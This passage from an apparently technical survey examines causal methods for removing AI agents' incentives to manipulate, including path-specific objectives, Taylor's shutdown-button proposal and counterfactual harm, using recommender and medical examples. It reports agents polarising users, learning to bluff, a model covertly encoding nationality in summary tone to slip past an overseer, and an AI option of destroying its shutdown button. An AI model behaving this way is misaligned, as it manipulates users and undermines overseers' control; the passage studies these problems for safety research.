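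*Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026), which proposes a way to build incentives into personal AI agents, calls the diagram approach descriptive for similar reasons. It tests whether an installed incentive changes what the agent does, and it counts an incentive that never enters the agent's decision problem as having no effect, however the incentive is described. This test usefully complements the diagram, but it covers only the situations that were tried, while a missing path in the diagram covers all situations.

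A path missing from the diagram must also be missing in reality. Everitt and colleagues give an example in which D is 0 or 1 and X copies D. In one version U = X + D, and in the other U = 2D. Every policy produces the same data in both versions, but only the first has a control incentive on X. Somebody would have to set X independently of D to find out which diagram is right.

Designers can often settle such questions by reading their own code, which shows whether the reward takes X as an input. They cannot check the users' side of the diagram this way. A designer who leaves out the arrow from post to opinion assumes that no user's opinion would change. A trial that finds equal rates of extreme opinion after both posts does not establish this, because opposite changes could cancel out. The trial would be enough for a control incentive wherever the mediation formula holds, since the formula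 uses only the distribution of opinions after each post, but it would not be enough for a response incentive, as the school example shows.

The verdict can also depend on what we call the agent. Carey discusses an example from the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano of a Q-learner, a program that estimates the reward each action will bring and takes the action with the highest estimate. If we model the whole program as an agent maximising reward, it can have a control incentive on the future state of its environment. If we model only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, the future state is a side effect and the incentive disappears. The program behaves identically under both descriptions, and its influence on the future may be just as closely fitted to its reward. Everitt, Fox and colleagues report the same problem with actor-critic systems, in which an actor chooses actions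 and a critic scores them. The actor behaves as if it were trying to control the state, although it fails the single-agent test.

Everitt and colleagues suggest rewarding the recommender for predicted clicks, using a separately trained model of each user's preferences. No path then runs from the post through the user's actual opinion to the reward, so the control incentive on opinion disappears, whatever the model predicts. But a model trained on ordinary logs, in which each post had already changed people's opinions before they clicked, would predict 0.38 for the inert post and 0.45 for the polarising one, and the recommender would keep showing the polarising post. Everitt and colleagues recognise this danger and say the model must predict what the original user would click, perhaps by learning from posts offered one at a time. If we assume that the inert post leaves opinions unchanged,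 the correct prediction for the polarising post is the nested counterfactual, which is 0.35 under the independence assumption and cannot be obtained from the diagram.

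## The view that agents should be trained to ignore effects through protected variables

A designer could use the nested counterfactual from the end of the last section as the recommender's training objective. The recommender would then be rewarded for the clicks each post would get if users kept the opinions that the inert post would have left them with. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022) generalize this idea in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*. The designer marks the parts of the environment that the agent should not use as a means to an end, and training rewards only the effects of its actions that do not pass through those parts. The recommender can still change users' opinions, but it gets no reward for doing so.

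### Delicate state

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the environment "delicate" if it is both manipulable and subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for. There may be no defensible ranking of political opinions, for example, or designers may have a ranking in mind but describe it badly. The right reward may also be unenforceable, since an agent that alters the program computing its reward may never receive the penalty for doing so. Rewarding an agent for moving the market price of an asset may be illegal. Designers may also want to keep roles separate, as when judges apply the law as it stands and ignore the political consequences.

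A manipulable state is one that deliberate action can easily harm. For the method to make an agent safe, the state must also be stable, meaning that accidental influence is unlikely to harm it.

Leaving the delicate state out of the reward function does not protect it. The original recommender was rewarded only for clicks, and it still polarised its users. Farquhar and colleagues also don't want to penalise every change in opinions or hold opinions constant. A recommender may show an article that changes its readers' minds, as long as that change is not what makes the article worth showing.

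### The path-specific objective

The formal setting is a Markov decision process, the standard model of decisions made in sequence. At each step an agent sees the current state, acts and receives a reward, and the next state depends only on the current state, the action and chance. Farquhar and colleagues factor the state into a delicate part Z and a "robust" part S, which contains everything else. For a recommender, S might include how often people visit and what they subscribe to, and Z might be their opinions. Each part can affect the other:

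S_{t+1} = f_S(S_t, Z_t, A_t, noise)

Z_{t+1} = f_Z(S_t, Z_t, A_t, noise)

The reward can depend on both parts and on the action A. To score an action a at time t, the designer needs a default action ā for comparison and a policy for the agent's later actions, normally the one the agent currently expects to follow.

The designer then deletes every arrow in the causal graph from an action or a robust state to a later delicate state. The designer keeps the arrows from each delicate state to the next, and from delicate states to rewards and robust states. In place of each deleted input, the delicate state receives the value that input would have had under ā, as in Pearl's definition of path-specific effects.

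After these deletions, nothing that a changes can reach Z. The delicate state therefore follows exactly the course it would have followed under ā, which we can write Z(ā). Everything else responds to a as usual, given that course. If U is the total reward, the path-specific effect of a is

U(a, Z(ā)) − U(ā)

The second term does not depend on a, so it makes no difference to which action is best. Maximising the path-specific effect therefore means maximising

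E[U(a, Z(ā))]

which is the expected return with the delicate state held to its default course. Farquhar and colleagues call this the path-specific objective.

The edited graph has no directed path from the action to any later delicate state, so by the graphical test in the last section, an agent that is optimal in the edited model has no instrumental control incentive on Z. Incentives depend on the objective for which a policy is optimal, and Farquhar and colleagues train the agent to be optimal in the edited model. An agent trained on ordinary reward could have the incentive, because the real environment still contains the deleted arrows. The forecast of Z(ā) can be inaccurate, since any forecast that the action cannot affect breaks the path.

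Proponents of this view say the resulting agent does not intend to use the delicate state. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) distinguishes intention, which concerns an agent's reasons for choosing its policy, from control incentives. But both require the same directed path through the outcome, so deleting that path also rules out the intention.

In the running example, with the inert post as the default, the polarising post scores 0.35 and the inert post 0.38, given the independence assumption from earlier. The recommender shows the inert post. With the polarising post as the default, 30% of users hold extreme opinions whatever the recommender does, and the scores become

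inert post: 0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.34

polarising post: 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.45

Now the recommender shows the polarising post. It has no control incentive on opinion in either case, so the absence of the incentive does not determine which post users see.

### Why experiments cannot settle the objective

When the action affects the delicate state in a single step, the only arrow to delete runs directly from A to Z. The objective is then a natural direct effect (plus a constant), and the mediation formula gives its value if the noise terms are independent. Avin and colleagues proved that, in models without hidden variables, a path-specific effect is identifiable exactly when it can be rewritten so that every deleted arrow starts at the action.

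With more than one step, the designer must also delete the arrow to Z₂ from S₁, the robust state just after the first action. The designer cannot move this deletion back to the action, because S₁ also affects later robust states and rewards along paths that count. S₁ is a recanting witness because we need its value under a to calculate those rewards and its value under ā to calculate Z₂.

Farquhar and colleagues recognise that this makes the objective unidentifiable from experiments, and they name S₁ as the cause. But they reverse the negation when they state the criterion, saying that an effect is unidentifiable when there is "no node" that is a recanting witness. In models without hidden variables, the effect is unidentifiable if and only if there *is* one.

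The problem can persist even if the robust state does not directly influence the delicate one. The agent usually observes S₁ before choosing its next action. That action affects Z₂ along an ignored path and S₂ along a counted one.

In some environments the two values of S₁ cause no difficulty. If S₁ is a known deterministic function of the starting state and the action, anyone can calculate both. How the values are paired also doesn't matter if Z never affects S and the reward is a sum of one term that depends on S and another that depends on Z. The objective is then the average of the first term under a plus the average of the second under ā, and experiments can measure both averages. The second term is the same for every action, so the designer could drop it. The objective is most useful when the value of a robust outcome depends on the delicate state, as when the clicks on a post depend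 on the reader's opinions, but the pairing can matter in those cases.

### Two populations that reverse the best action

Suppose a news app has a Blue channel and a Green channel, and each user subscribes to one of them. The app can use three layouts. The default layout, ā, lists Blue above Green. Layout a lists Green above Blue. Layout b offers only Blue. Let S be 1 if a user subscribes to Blue and 0 if they subscribe to Green. In trials, half the users subscribe to Blue under ā, half do so under a, and everyone does under b.

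Users' political opinions, Z, are the delicate state. Over time they come to match the channel (Z = S). The app earns a reward of 1 from each user whose channel and opinion match, because those users click.

Opinions always end up matching the channel, so every layout earns an ordinary reward of 1. Under the path-specific objective, opinions instead follow the course they would have taken under ā. The scores are

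score of a = P(S(a) = Z(ā)) = P(S(a) = S(ā))

score of b = P(1 = Z(ā)) = P(S(ā) = 1) = 1/2

The score of a is the share of users who would choose the same channel under both layouts. In one possible population, half the users like the Blue presenter, half like the Green one, and they all choose by presenter regardless of the order of the list. Everyone then chooses the same channel under a as under ā, so a scores 1.

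In another possible population, half the people take whatever is at the top of the list and half take whatever is at the bottom. Reversing the list changes everyone's channel, so a scores 0.

| | Users choose by presenter | Users choose by position |
|---|---|---|
| Share subscribing to Blue under ā | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share subscribing to Blue under a | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Share subscribing to Blue under b | 1 | 1 |
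| Score of a | 1 | 0 |
| Score of b | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Better of a and b | a | b |

No experiment on these variables can distinguish the two populations. Assigning layouts at random gives the same subscription rates in both. If channels were assigned directly, opinions would follow them in both populations, and if opinions could be assigned too, users in both would click whenever their channel and opinion matched. If a share m of users choose by position and the rest by presenter, layout a scores 1 − m, so experiments cannot rule out any score from 0 to 1. Layout a is better than b if m is below one half and worse if m is above one half.

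If using the default layout ā carried no penalty, it would always score 1, because a user's channel under ā always matches the opinion they would have had under ā. The app would then not need to choose between a and b. But rewards can depend directly on the action. If using ā lowers the reward by 0.6 per user, perhaps through lost advertising, ā scores 0.4. The best of the three layouts is then a if people choose by presenter and b if they choose by position.

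### Three ways to fill in the default course

Farquhar and colleagues offer three ways to estimate the default course of the delicate state. Each estimate must not depend on anything the current action affects, because that dependence would restore the path to Z. It also must not depend on the policy the agent is learning, because the usual proofs that training converges would then no longer apply.

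They consider the policy baseline the most principled approach. The designer picks a trustworthy default policy and works out how the delicate state would evolve if the agent followed it from now on. This requires a model of the whole system that is good enough to predict the effects of a policy that may never have run. In their recommender simulation, the default policy recommends topics at random.

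*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) shows what such a prediction involves outside a hand-built model. It trains a neural network to estimate what users' preferences would have been under a different recommender, and checks the estimates against simulated users whose counterfactual preferences are available. Estimation was harder when the different recommender picked items at random. One likely reason, according to the paper, is that the network had to predict the effects of a policy unlike the one in its training data.

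Farquhar and colleagues also reinterpret a 2020 proposal by Krueger, Maharaj and Leike as a restricted policy baseline. In that proposal, a population of recommenders keeps swapping user groups so that a recommender does not benefit from the changes it causes in its own users. But each recommender returns to the same group every few steps, so the swapping weakens the control incentive without removing it.

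With a state baseline, the designer replaces the default policy with a rule for how the delicate state tends to change, such as "each user's preference for their favourite topic grows slightly at every step". The designer needs to know how opinions normally drift, but not how posts, subscriptions and opinions interact.

The simplest option is to hold the delicate state at its present value. This requires only a record of that value and some reason to expect little change. The frozen model of user preferences described in the last section works this way. So does one method in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), in which the agent judges future states by its present reward function, even if that function has changed by then.

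The policy and state baselines both draw the delicate state from a probability distribution, given the present state. For the policy baseline, this is the distribution of Z after a given number of steps of the default policy. A platform could estimate it by giving the default policy to a random sample of users, if it could measure their opinions. But a fresh draw from this distribution is not the opinion that the *same* user would have had, so it breaks the link between S(a) and Z(ā) that experiments could not reveal.

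The news app example shows how much this changes the scores. Suppose a user's present opinion is Green, present opinions do not affect the choice of channel, and the state baseline gives a Green user a one in ten chance of turning Blue.

| Opinion used for scoring | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|
| The same user's opinion under ā, if users choose by presenter | 1 | 0.5 |
| The same user's opinion under ā, if users choose by position | 0 | 0.5 |
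| A fresh draw from opinions under ā (policy baseline) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A fresh draw from the drift rule (state baseline) | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| The user's present opinion (fixed state) | 0.5 | 0 |

The last three rows are the same in both populations, so the methods designers would use in practice can avoid the identification problem by replacing the path-specific objective with a different quantity. They all remove the control incentive, but none gives *a* the score of 1 or 0 that the definition requires.

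In reply to the identification problem, Farquhar and colleagues say that the objective becomes identifiable under further assumptions, such as counterfactual independence, which a designer can assume in a simulated environment. They add that milder assumptions may give bounds on it in some cases. Because the designer controls the random numbers in a simulator, they can run the app with layout a, rerun it with ā and the same random numbers, and observe both channels for the same simulated user.

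This gives an exact answer for the simulator, but the answer depends on how the programmer used the random numbers. If one coin flip decides the channel the same way under both layouts, a scores 1. If the program reverses the coin when the layout changes, a scores 0. If it flips a separate coin for each layout, which makes the two channels independent, a scores 0.5, as with a fresh draw. All three programs produce the same subscription rates, so data on real users could not show which one correctly describes them. Assuming counterfactual independence means choosing the last program, which is a reasonable convention for training but not something the designer has learned about people.

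### Taylor's proposal

In an online post from 2016, *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, the AI safety researcher Jessica Taylor formalised an earlier version of the idea, which Chris Olah had suggested. Let A be the action, B the quantity whose influence the agent should ignore, and C the outcome that determines utility. For two distributions over actions, d and d′, Taylor defines

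v_d(d′) = E[U(C)]

where A is drawn from d, A′ from d′, B from P(B | do(A)), and C from P(C | do(A′), do(B)). In words, B behaves as if the agent were following d, while everything else responds to d′. A distribution d is optimal if no d′ scores higher than d itself when B behaves as it would under d. The agent's own behaviour therefore serves as the default, and a fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one optimal distribution exists.

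This formula contains only interventional distributions, and B is drawn independently of what it would have been for the same user under another action. In the variant population from the first section, where reactions to the polarising post differ by type of user, Taylor's formula still gives the polarising post 0.35 when the inert post is the default, although the nested counterfactual is 0.40. With ā as the default, the formula gives layouts a and b 0.5 in both populations of the news app. Experiments could determine all of these scores if someone could set B directly, which is easy for a button but hard for an opinion. Farquhar and colleagues present their framework as a generalisation of Taylor's to several time steps and to interactions between robust and delicate states, but it also replaces a quantity that experiments can determine with one that they can't.

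A drawback of using the agent's own behaviour as the default is that Taylor's condition may not favour one policy over another. In the running example, a recommender that always shows the inert post satisfies the condition, because the inert post earns 0.38 and the polarising post 0.35 given the opinions that this policy produces. A recommender that always shows the polarising post also satisfies it, because the polarising post then earns 0.45 and the inert post 0.34. A fixed default of showing the inert post favours the first policy.

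Taylor's own example is an AI with a shutdown button and four options, each with a utility that depends on whether the button ends up pressed. The GreaterWrong copy of the post lists the options as follows.

| Action | Button in reality | Utility if not pressed | Utility if pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shut down | not pressed | 0 | 10 |
| Press the button, then shut down | pressed | 0 | 5 |
| Make 10 paperclips | pressed | 10 | 0 |
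| Destroy the button, make 9 paperclips | not pressed | 9 | 0 |

No single action is optimal. If the AI always shuts down, nobody presses the button, so it would do better to make paperclips. If it always makes 10 paperclips, someone presses the button, so it would do better to shut down. The only solution is to shut down half the time and make 10 paperclips the other half. The button then has a 50% chance of being pressed, and both actions score 5, compared with 4.5 for destroying the button and 2.5 for pressing it. The AI therefore has no reason to interfere with the button. But its actual utility is always 0, because the button is unpressed whenever it shuts down and pressed whenever it makes paperclips. The score of 5 comes entirely from pairing each action with button states that the action does not produce.

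*A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, a reply to Taylor's post, suggests drawing B from a separate, fixed distribution over actions, much as the policy baseline later did. A commenter objected that this distribution may not match the AI's actual behaviour. If the reference behaviour is random and nobody presses the button in response to it, the AI will be confident that nobody will press the button and will not check.

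Another commenter found a way to exploit the reply's formula. The AI could enter a lottery and arrange for the button to be pressed if it loses. When the formula evaluates the case where the button is not pressed, it includes only the outcomes in which the AI won. This works because the formula conditions on the button's state as if it had been observed. Taylor's version prevents this by setting the button with do(B), which gives no information about the lottery.

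Another problem with Taylor's version is that the AI ignores evidence about the button as well as its own influence on it. Suppose that someone will press the button if and only if a coin lands heads, and the AI sees the coin. A paperclip is useful only if the button is pressed, and a staple only if it is not, so the AI should make a paperclip after heads and a staple after tails. But the formula draws B independently of the coin, so if paperclips are worth slightly more, the AI makes a paperclip every time. The policy baseline of Farquhar and colleagues avoids this by forecasting the delicate state from the current state at each step, so the forecast takes the coin into account if the current state includes it.

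### Later uses and extensions

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applied path-specific objectives to two small games. In one, an agent that is strong with probability 0.9 decides whether to defend or retreat. An opponent sees this decision, but not the agent's strength, and chooses whether to attack. The agent earns 2 if the opponent does not attack, and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. Always defending earns 2.9 on average and honesty earns 2.8, so an ordinary agent learns to bluff when it is weak. With the arrow from the agent's decision to the opponent's deleted, the agent's decision affects only the second reward, and the agent becomes honest.

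In the other game, the agent knows a number that another player has to guess, and its reward depends only on that guess. With the arrow deleted, the agent's messages don't affect its reward, so it learns nothing. Sahbane and colleagues point out that the method prevents persuasion, teaching and coordination as well as deception. Their alternative, which accepts a new policy only after checking it for deception, found the best honest policy in both games. Each game lasts a single step and the deleted arrow starts at the agent's decision, so neither game tests the method in a case with a recanting witness.

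A related objective appears in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024), which studies AI systems that can change what people want. Its "natural shifts" objective judges each action by the preferences that a person would have had if the system had done nothing:

Σ_t Σ_θ P(θ_t = θ | inaction) × R_θ(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})

Here θ is a person's state of mind and R_θ is how they would evaluate events in that state. The paper traces this idea to the path-specific objective, but its formula uses only the overall distribution of θ under inaction and, like Taylor's formula, drops the pairing within individuals. A trial in which some users had no recommender could in principle supply that distribution.

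The paper then shows that the natural shifts objective can go wrong even when this distribution is known. In one example, the objective leads a system to leave a man called Bob alone rather than turn him into a conspiracy theorist who would be glad of the change. But in another, the system encourages Derek to become a poet because he would currently value being one, although being one would make him hate it. In a third, the system keeps serving clickbait because the objective scores every post by the tastes of users who never became disillusioned, whereas real users would become disillusioned and enjoy the app less. An agent that ignores effects through people's preferences has no incentive to exploit those effects, but also none to avoid the harmful ones.

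*MONA*, a later paper with Farquhar as lead author, takes a different approach and uses a training method (described in the last section) that needs no default course. One of its experiments shows how easily a forecast can reintroduce the agent's influence. A language model had to summarise loan applications and then decide on them without using the applicant's nationality. When the overseer based its approval on the result of letting a frozen copy of the model finish the task, the model learned to encode nationality in the tone of its summaries. Although the copy's policy was fixed, it picked up nationality from the summaries it read.

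*Agent-Specific Effects* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) extends path-specific effects to settings with several decision-makers. In its main example, an AI suggests treatments for a patient with sepsis and a clinician can override it. The aim is to measure how much of an AI suggestion's effect on the patient came through the clinician's reactions. A path-specific effect is misleading over several steps because it has the clinician respond to an AI whose later actions are held fixed. The paper's measure lets the clinician respond to the AI's changed behaviour, but evaluates the outcome using the AI's original actions.

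This quantity is not identifiable in general either. Triantafyllou and colleagues identify the version for a particular past case by assuming "noise monotonicity", which for variables with two values implies that no action pushes some individuals one way and others the opposite way. In the news app, this means that switching from ā to a could not move some users from Blue to Green and others from Green to Blue. Since the two layouts have equal subscription rates, nobody would change channel, and a would score 1. Triantafyllou and colleagues also prove that noise monotonicity does not restrict which probability distributions a model can produce. The population that chooses by position violates the assumption, but its data fit a model that satisfies it.

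## The view that safety definitions should avoid untestable comparisons

If we assume noise monotonicity, layout *a* has a definite score, but no data on users could show that the score is wrong. Some statisticians think quantities like this should play no part in decisions. On their view, a definition of safe behaviour should refer only to outcomes that someone could observe after taking some action, and designers should replace any definition that refers to anything else.

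### Decisions without counterfactuals

The statistician Philip Dawid has defended this position for more than two decades. His *Causal Inference without Counterfactuals* (2000) argues that counterfactuals are unnecessary for predicting the effects of an action, and potentially misleading. Nobody can observe them or check assumptions about them, but conclusions may depend on those assumptions. His *Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality* (2021) develops the alternative, which treats causal inference as a way of using existing data to help someone make a decision.

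Choosing between the recommender's two posts requires only the distribution of opinions and clicks after each one. Suppose the designer values a click at 1 and subtracts c for each extreme user. The inert post is then worth 0.38 − 0.1c and the polarising post 0.45 − 0.3c, so the inert post is better if c is above 0.35. The choice does not depend on whether the users who are extreme after the inert post would also have been extreme after the polarising one. Dawid regards that sort of fact as unknowable and irrelevant to the choice.

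A designer can give up counterfactuals and still use causal diagrams. *Comment on: "Decision-theoretic foundations for statistical causality"* (Shpitser, 2022) describes Dawid's approach as using graphs, interventions and decision nodes, but no potential outcomes. Even Pearl (2022), in *Causation and decision*, finds the approach compatible with causal graphs in many respects. A designer who followed Dawid could keep materiality, value of information and value of control, because these compare the utilities that different policies attain. They could also keep an impact penalty that measures the distance between two outcome distributions. Response incentives, control incentives and the path-specific objective would need new definitions.

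In *A Conversation with A. Philip Dawid* (2023), Dawid calls Pearl's counterfactual approach to personalised medicine "utterly meaningless". He also worries about counterfactual definitions of algorithmic fairness. The school example shows why, since no experiment could determine whether the predictor was fair to everyone or to no one.

Dawid's 2000 argument is about predicting what actions will do. It shows that a designer can choose a post without knowing how many users each post turns, but not that the designer should be indifferent to that number.

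### A case where cross-world independence fails

The mediation formula lets designers calculate natural effects from experiments if they assume cross-world independence. Nobody can test this assumption, which might not matter much if it were nearly always true. But James Robins, Thomas Richardson and Ilya Shpitser describe a case in *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* where it fails for an ordinary reason.

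They imagine two studies of ivermectin, a drug for river blindness. In a trial, researchers assign the drug at random. The drug kills larvae in the eye, which can set off an immune reaction that damages sight, so a clinic monitors the participants and offers immune-suppressing drugs to those who need them. Outside the trial there is no clinic, and people decide for themselves whether to buy ivermectin from local shops. The natural direct effect is the benefit of adding the clinic while people keep to their own choices about ivermectin.

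Outside the trial, the people who take ivermectin are those more willing to accept medical care, so they would also accept the clinic's help. The clinic can therefore protect the people at risk of the side effect. The mediation formula does not account for this because it takes the choices from one study and the outcomes from the other.

As an invented example, suppose half the population accepts any care offered and the other half accepts none. Without ivermectin, 40% of people lose vision. Ivermectin prevents this, but 20% of those who take it lose vision to the immune reaction unless they accept treatment for that reaction.

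| | Share losing vision |
|---|---|
| Own choice of ivermectin, no clinic | 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.30 |
| Own choice of ivermectin, with clinic | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 |
| The same quantity according to the mediation formula | 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.25 |

The 0.1 in the last row is the rate of vision loss among trial participants on ivermectin, half of whom refuse the clinic's help. The formula gives only half of the clinic's true benefit. Yet this example satisfies every independence between trial membership, ivermectin and vision that an experiment could check.

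Without the cross-world assumption, experiments give only bounds on a natural direct effect. The recommender's nested quantity, the click rate on the polarising post with opinions as the inert post would have left them, lies between 0.2 and 0.4. An earlier section derived the upper bound. For the lower bound, 30% of users would click on the polarising post if all users were moderate. Only 10% of users would be extreme after the inert post, so at least 20% of users would be moderate after it and would click on the polarising post. The click rate for the inert post is 0.38, so the direct effect lies between −0.18 and +0.02. A designer who assumes only what experiments could check therefore does not know which post scores higher under the path-specific objective.

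### Harm as a comparison with what would have happened

Supporters of counterfactual definitions reply that some of the things we want from safe agents can't be expressed without them. Their main example is harm. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from a standard philosophical account on which an action harms a person if the person would have been better off had the agent not performed it. They turn this into a formula. If the agent took action a, the outcome was y and the default action was ā, then

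harm = Σ P(Y(ā) = y* | a, y) × max(0, utility of y* − utility of y)

where the sum runs over the outcomes y* that the default might have produced. Benefit is the same with the two utilities swapped. The default depends on the question. For a drug's side effects it might be a placebo, and for a doctor's negligence it might be standard clinical practice.

Richens and colleagues give the example of a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the other 40%, half of whom die. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%. Both treatments leave 80% of patients alive. But treatment 1 kills nobody who would have lived without it, so its expected harm is 0. Half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have survived untreated, so its expected harm is 0.1. They say that doctors systematically prefer treatment 1.

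They prove that an action's gain in expected utility over the default equals its expected benefit minus its expected harm. This is 0.3 − 0 for treatment 1 and 0.4 − 0.1 for treatment 2. An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the two, because it will always accept more harm in return for an equal amount of benefit. Richens and colleagues instead have the agent maximise

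utility − λ × harm

where λ measures its aversion to harm. Treatment 1 then scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ.

A designer could get the same choice by adding a small bonus for treatment 1. But if conditions changed so that treatment 1 became the one that kills patients, while the survival rates stayed the same, the bonus would favour the harmful treatment. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that algorithms unable to reason counterfactually are guaranteed to pursue harmful policies after certain changes in their environment.

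Harm aversion also differs from risk aversion. In another of their examples, Alice has invested $80 and her expected return is $100, with a standard deviation of $100. An AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximises expected return will multiply by 20, and one that is sufficiently risk-averse will cancel. Compared with leaving the investment alone, multiplying by 20 has an expected harm of about $158, because it magnifies any loss, and cancelling has an expected harm of about $51, because Alice misses out on any return above $80. The trade causes no harm, and an assistant with λ above about 12 would choose it.

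### Objections to counterfactual harm

In *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, Dawid and Senn (2023) call the use of such quantities to choose treatments "dangerously misguided". In *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, Sarvet and Stensrud (2023) say they promote neither side, but they give the more detailed case against this use. They contrast counterfactual harm with "interventionist" harm, which a treatment causes if patients with the same relevant features do worse on average with it than without it. A trial can measure interventionist harm, but it can determine the probability of counterfactual harm only if the outcome is certain under at least one of the two options.

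Neither of the treatments above meets that condition. A trial would find that 50% of patients survive untreated and 80% survive with either treatment. By the bounds from the first section, the share of patients each treatment kills could be anywhere from 0 to 0.2. The figures of 0 and 0.1 come from the description of how the treatments work. Richens and colleagues accept that their objective requires a causal model, and say that one can compute a tight upper bound on harm when the model is unknown. But that bound is 0.2 for both treatments here, so an agent that penalised this bound would again be indifferent between them.

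A sceptic could also distinguish the treatments by recording causes of death. Everyone who dies after treatment 2 dies of the treatment, and everyone who dies after treatment 1 dies of the disease. An agent could therefore learn to avoid deaths from treatment using only observed outcomes. It would put the rate of such deaths at 0.2 rather than 0.1, because a post-mortem can't show which of these patients would have died anyway. This method works for poisons and allergic reactions, but no similar examination can show what caused a person's opinion.

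Sarvet and Stensrud also point out that policies chosen to limit counterfactual harm will usually lead to more deaths than policies chosen to minimise deaths. Suppose treatment 2 cured 84% of patients and killed 16%, half of whom would have lived without it. With λ = 1 it would score 0.84 − 0.08 = 0.76, so the agent would choose treatment 1, and four more patients in every hundred would die. Someone might accept those deaths because they think killing a patient is worse than failing to save one. Sarvet and Stensrud answer that patients would almost never learn which of the two had happened to them, so nobody could judge from observed results whether the policy had achieved its aim.

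They also doubt that "first, do no harm" means avoiding counterfactual harm. Doctors may prescribe a new treatment once trials have shown it to be no worse than the old one. Some patients who would have lived on the old treatment may die on the new one, but a doctor who prescribes it has still met the accepted standard of care.

In the opinion example, let a user's utility be 1 if moderate and 0 if extreme, with the inert post as the default. The harm of the polarising post is the share of users it turns extreme, which is 0.3 − a, where a is the share of "always" users. The harm lies between 0.2 and 0.3. The benefit is the share of users it keeps moderate, 0.1 − a. The benefit minus the harm is −0.2 whatever a is, so the post is harmful on both definitions.

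The definitions can lead to different recommendations when the designer weighs harm against clicks. The polarising post gets 0.07 more clicks per user. If the designer subtracts λ for each user whom the post turns extreme, the recommender switches to the inert post when λ exceeds 0.35 in Model 1 and 0.23 in Model 2. When λ is between those values, the choice depends on a. If the designer instead penalises the rise in the overall rate of extreme opinions, the threshold is 0.35 in both models, the same as c above.

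A designer who keeps the counterfactual penalty also needs a rule for choosing between posts when a score is known only as a range. At λ = 0.25, the polarising post scores between 0.375 and 0.40, and the inert post scores 0.38. A designer who wants the best guaranteed score will choose the inert post. One who wants to minimise the largest possible regret will choose the polarising post, because it could be at most 0.005 worse than the inert post, while the inert post could be 0.02 worse than the polarising one. Sarvet and Stensrud object to this freedom to choose a rule, because the two designers would disagree even with unlimited data.

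But interventionist harm is zero even if the polarising post radicalises half of users and calms the other half, an effect many people would care about.

### Pearl's reply and what patients' own choices reveal

Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl replied that decision-makers need counterfactuals, which they compared to the imaginary numbers engineers use to reach conclusions about real quantities. They gave an example of a drug and argued that only a counterfactual analysis would detect its harm. Sarvet and Stensrud (2024) reanalysed the example in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*.

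In a trial, 51% of treated men die, compared with 79% of untreated men. These rates alone are consistent with the drug killing anywhere from 0% to 21% of men. Mueller and Pearl then add records of men who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, and find that it kills exactly 21%.

Sarvet and Stensrud point out that the same records show what each man would choose if left alone. With that information, the averaging argument from the first section gives the death rates for each group. The rates below follow from the effects they report.

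| If left alone, these men would | Share of men | Die if treated | Die if untreated |
|---|---|---|---|
| take the drug | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| refuse the drug | 30% | 100% | 30% |
| All men | 100% | 51% | 79% |

The drug harms the men who would refuse it, even by the interventionist definition. Letting men choose whether to take it would reduce the death rate to 30%, and showing this requires no counterfactual about any individual.

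Sarvet and Stensrud prove that the two kinds of analysis always agree in this way. With trial data alone, the lowest possible share of people harmed is the average harmful effect, or zero if the treatment is not harmful on average. So a counterfactual analysis can show that somebody was harmed only when the average effect already shows it. With the extra records, it can show this only when the treatment is harmful on average among those who would choose it or among those who would refuse it.

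The result covers whether an analysis can detect any harm, not how much harm there is. It also assumes nothing about how treatments work, so it leaves out information such as the knowledge that treatment 2 kills patients and treatment 1 does not. Mueller and Pearl's example gives an exact figure only because, unusually, the men in each group would certainly die if they did the opposite of what they would choose.

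### Chance instead of hidden types

The argument so far assumes that each user has a type that determines how they would respond to either post. Dawid and Vanessa Didelez compared such types to an imaginary can-opener, because they may not correspond to any real characteristic of a person. In *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered*, Beckers (2025) agrees that models should include only variables that stand for real properties, but disagrees that this makes counterfactuals meaningless.

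Pearl's method makes any random process deterministic by adding hidden variables like the user types. Beckers argues that these variables may not exist even in a deterministic world. A deterministic system can look random when we describe it in coarser terms, and there may be no real property we could add to that description to remove the randomness. Beckers therefore takes a model that includes every real cause of its variables and treats any remaining variation as chance. Once the real causes are fixed, a person's potential outcomes are independent of each other.

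If only the post and chance determined opinions, this method would put the harm in the running example at 27%, because the polarising post would turn 0.9 × 0.3 = 27% of users extreme. But suppose a tenth of users have a fiery temperament that makes them extreme after either post, and nobody else becomes extreme after the inert one. Temperament is a real cause, so it belongs in the model, and the harm falls to 20%. The answer depends on whether the model has left out any real causes. Beckers says the method is useful only where someone can establish this, as with computer programs and other systems people have built. That would include the recommender's software but not its users.

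The same reasoning makes treatment 1 look less harmless. If something about each patient settles in advance whether they would survive untreated, treatment 1 kills nobody who would have lived. But if survival is a matter of chance, a patient for whom treatment 1 did nothing might die with it and yet have survived without it. The probability of that combination is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.1, which is also the expected harm of treatment 2.

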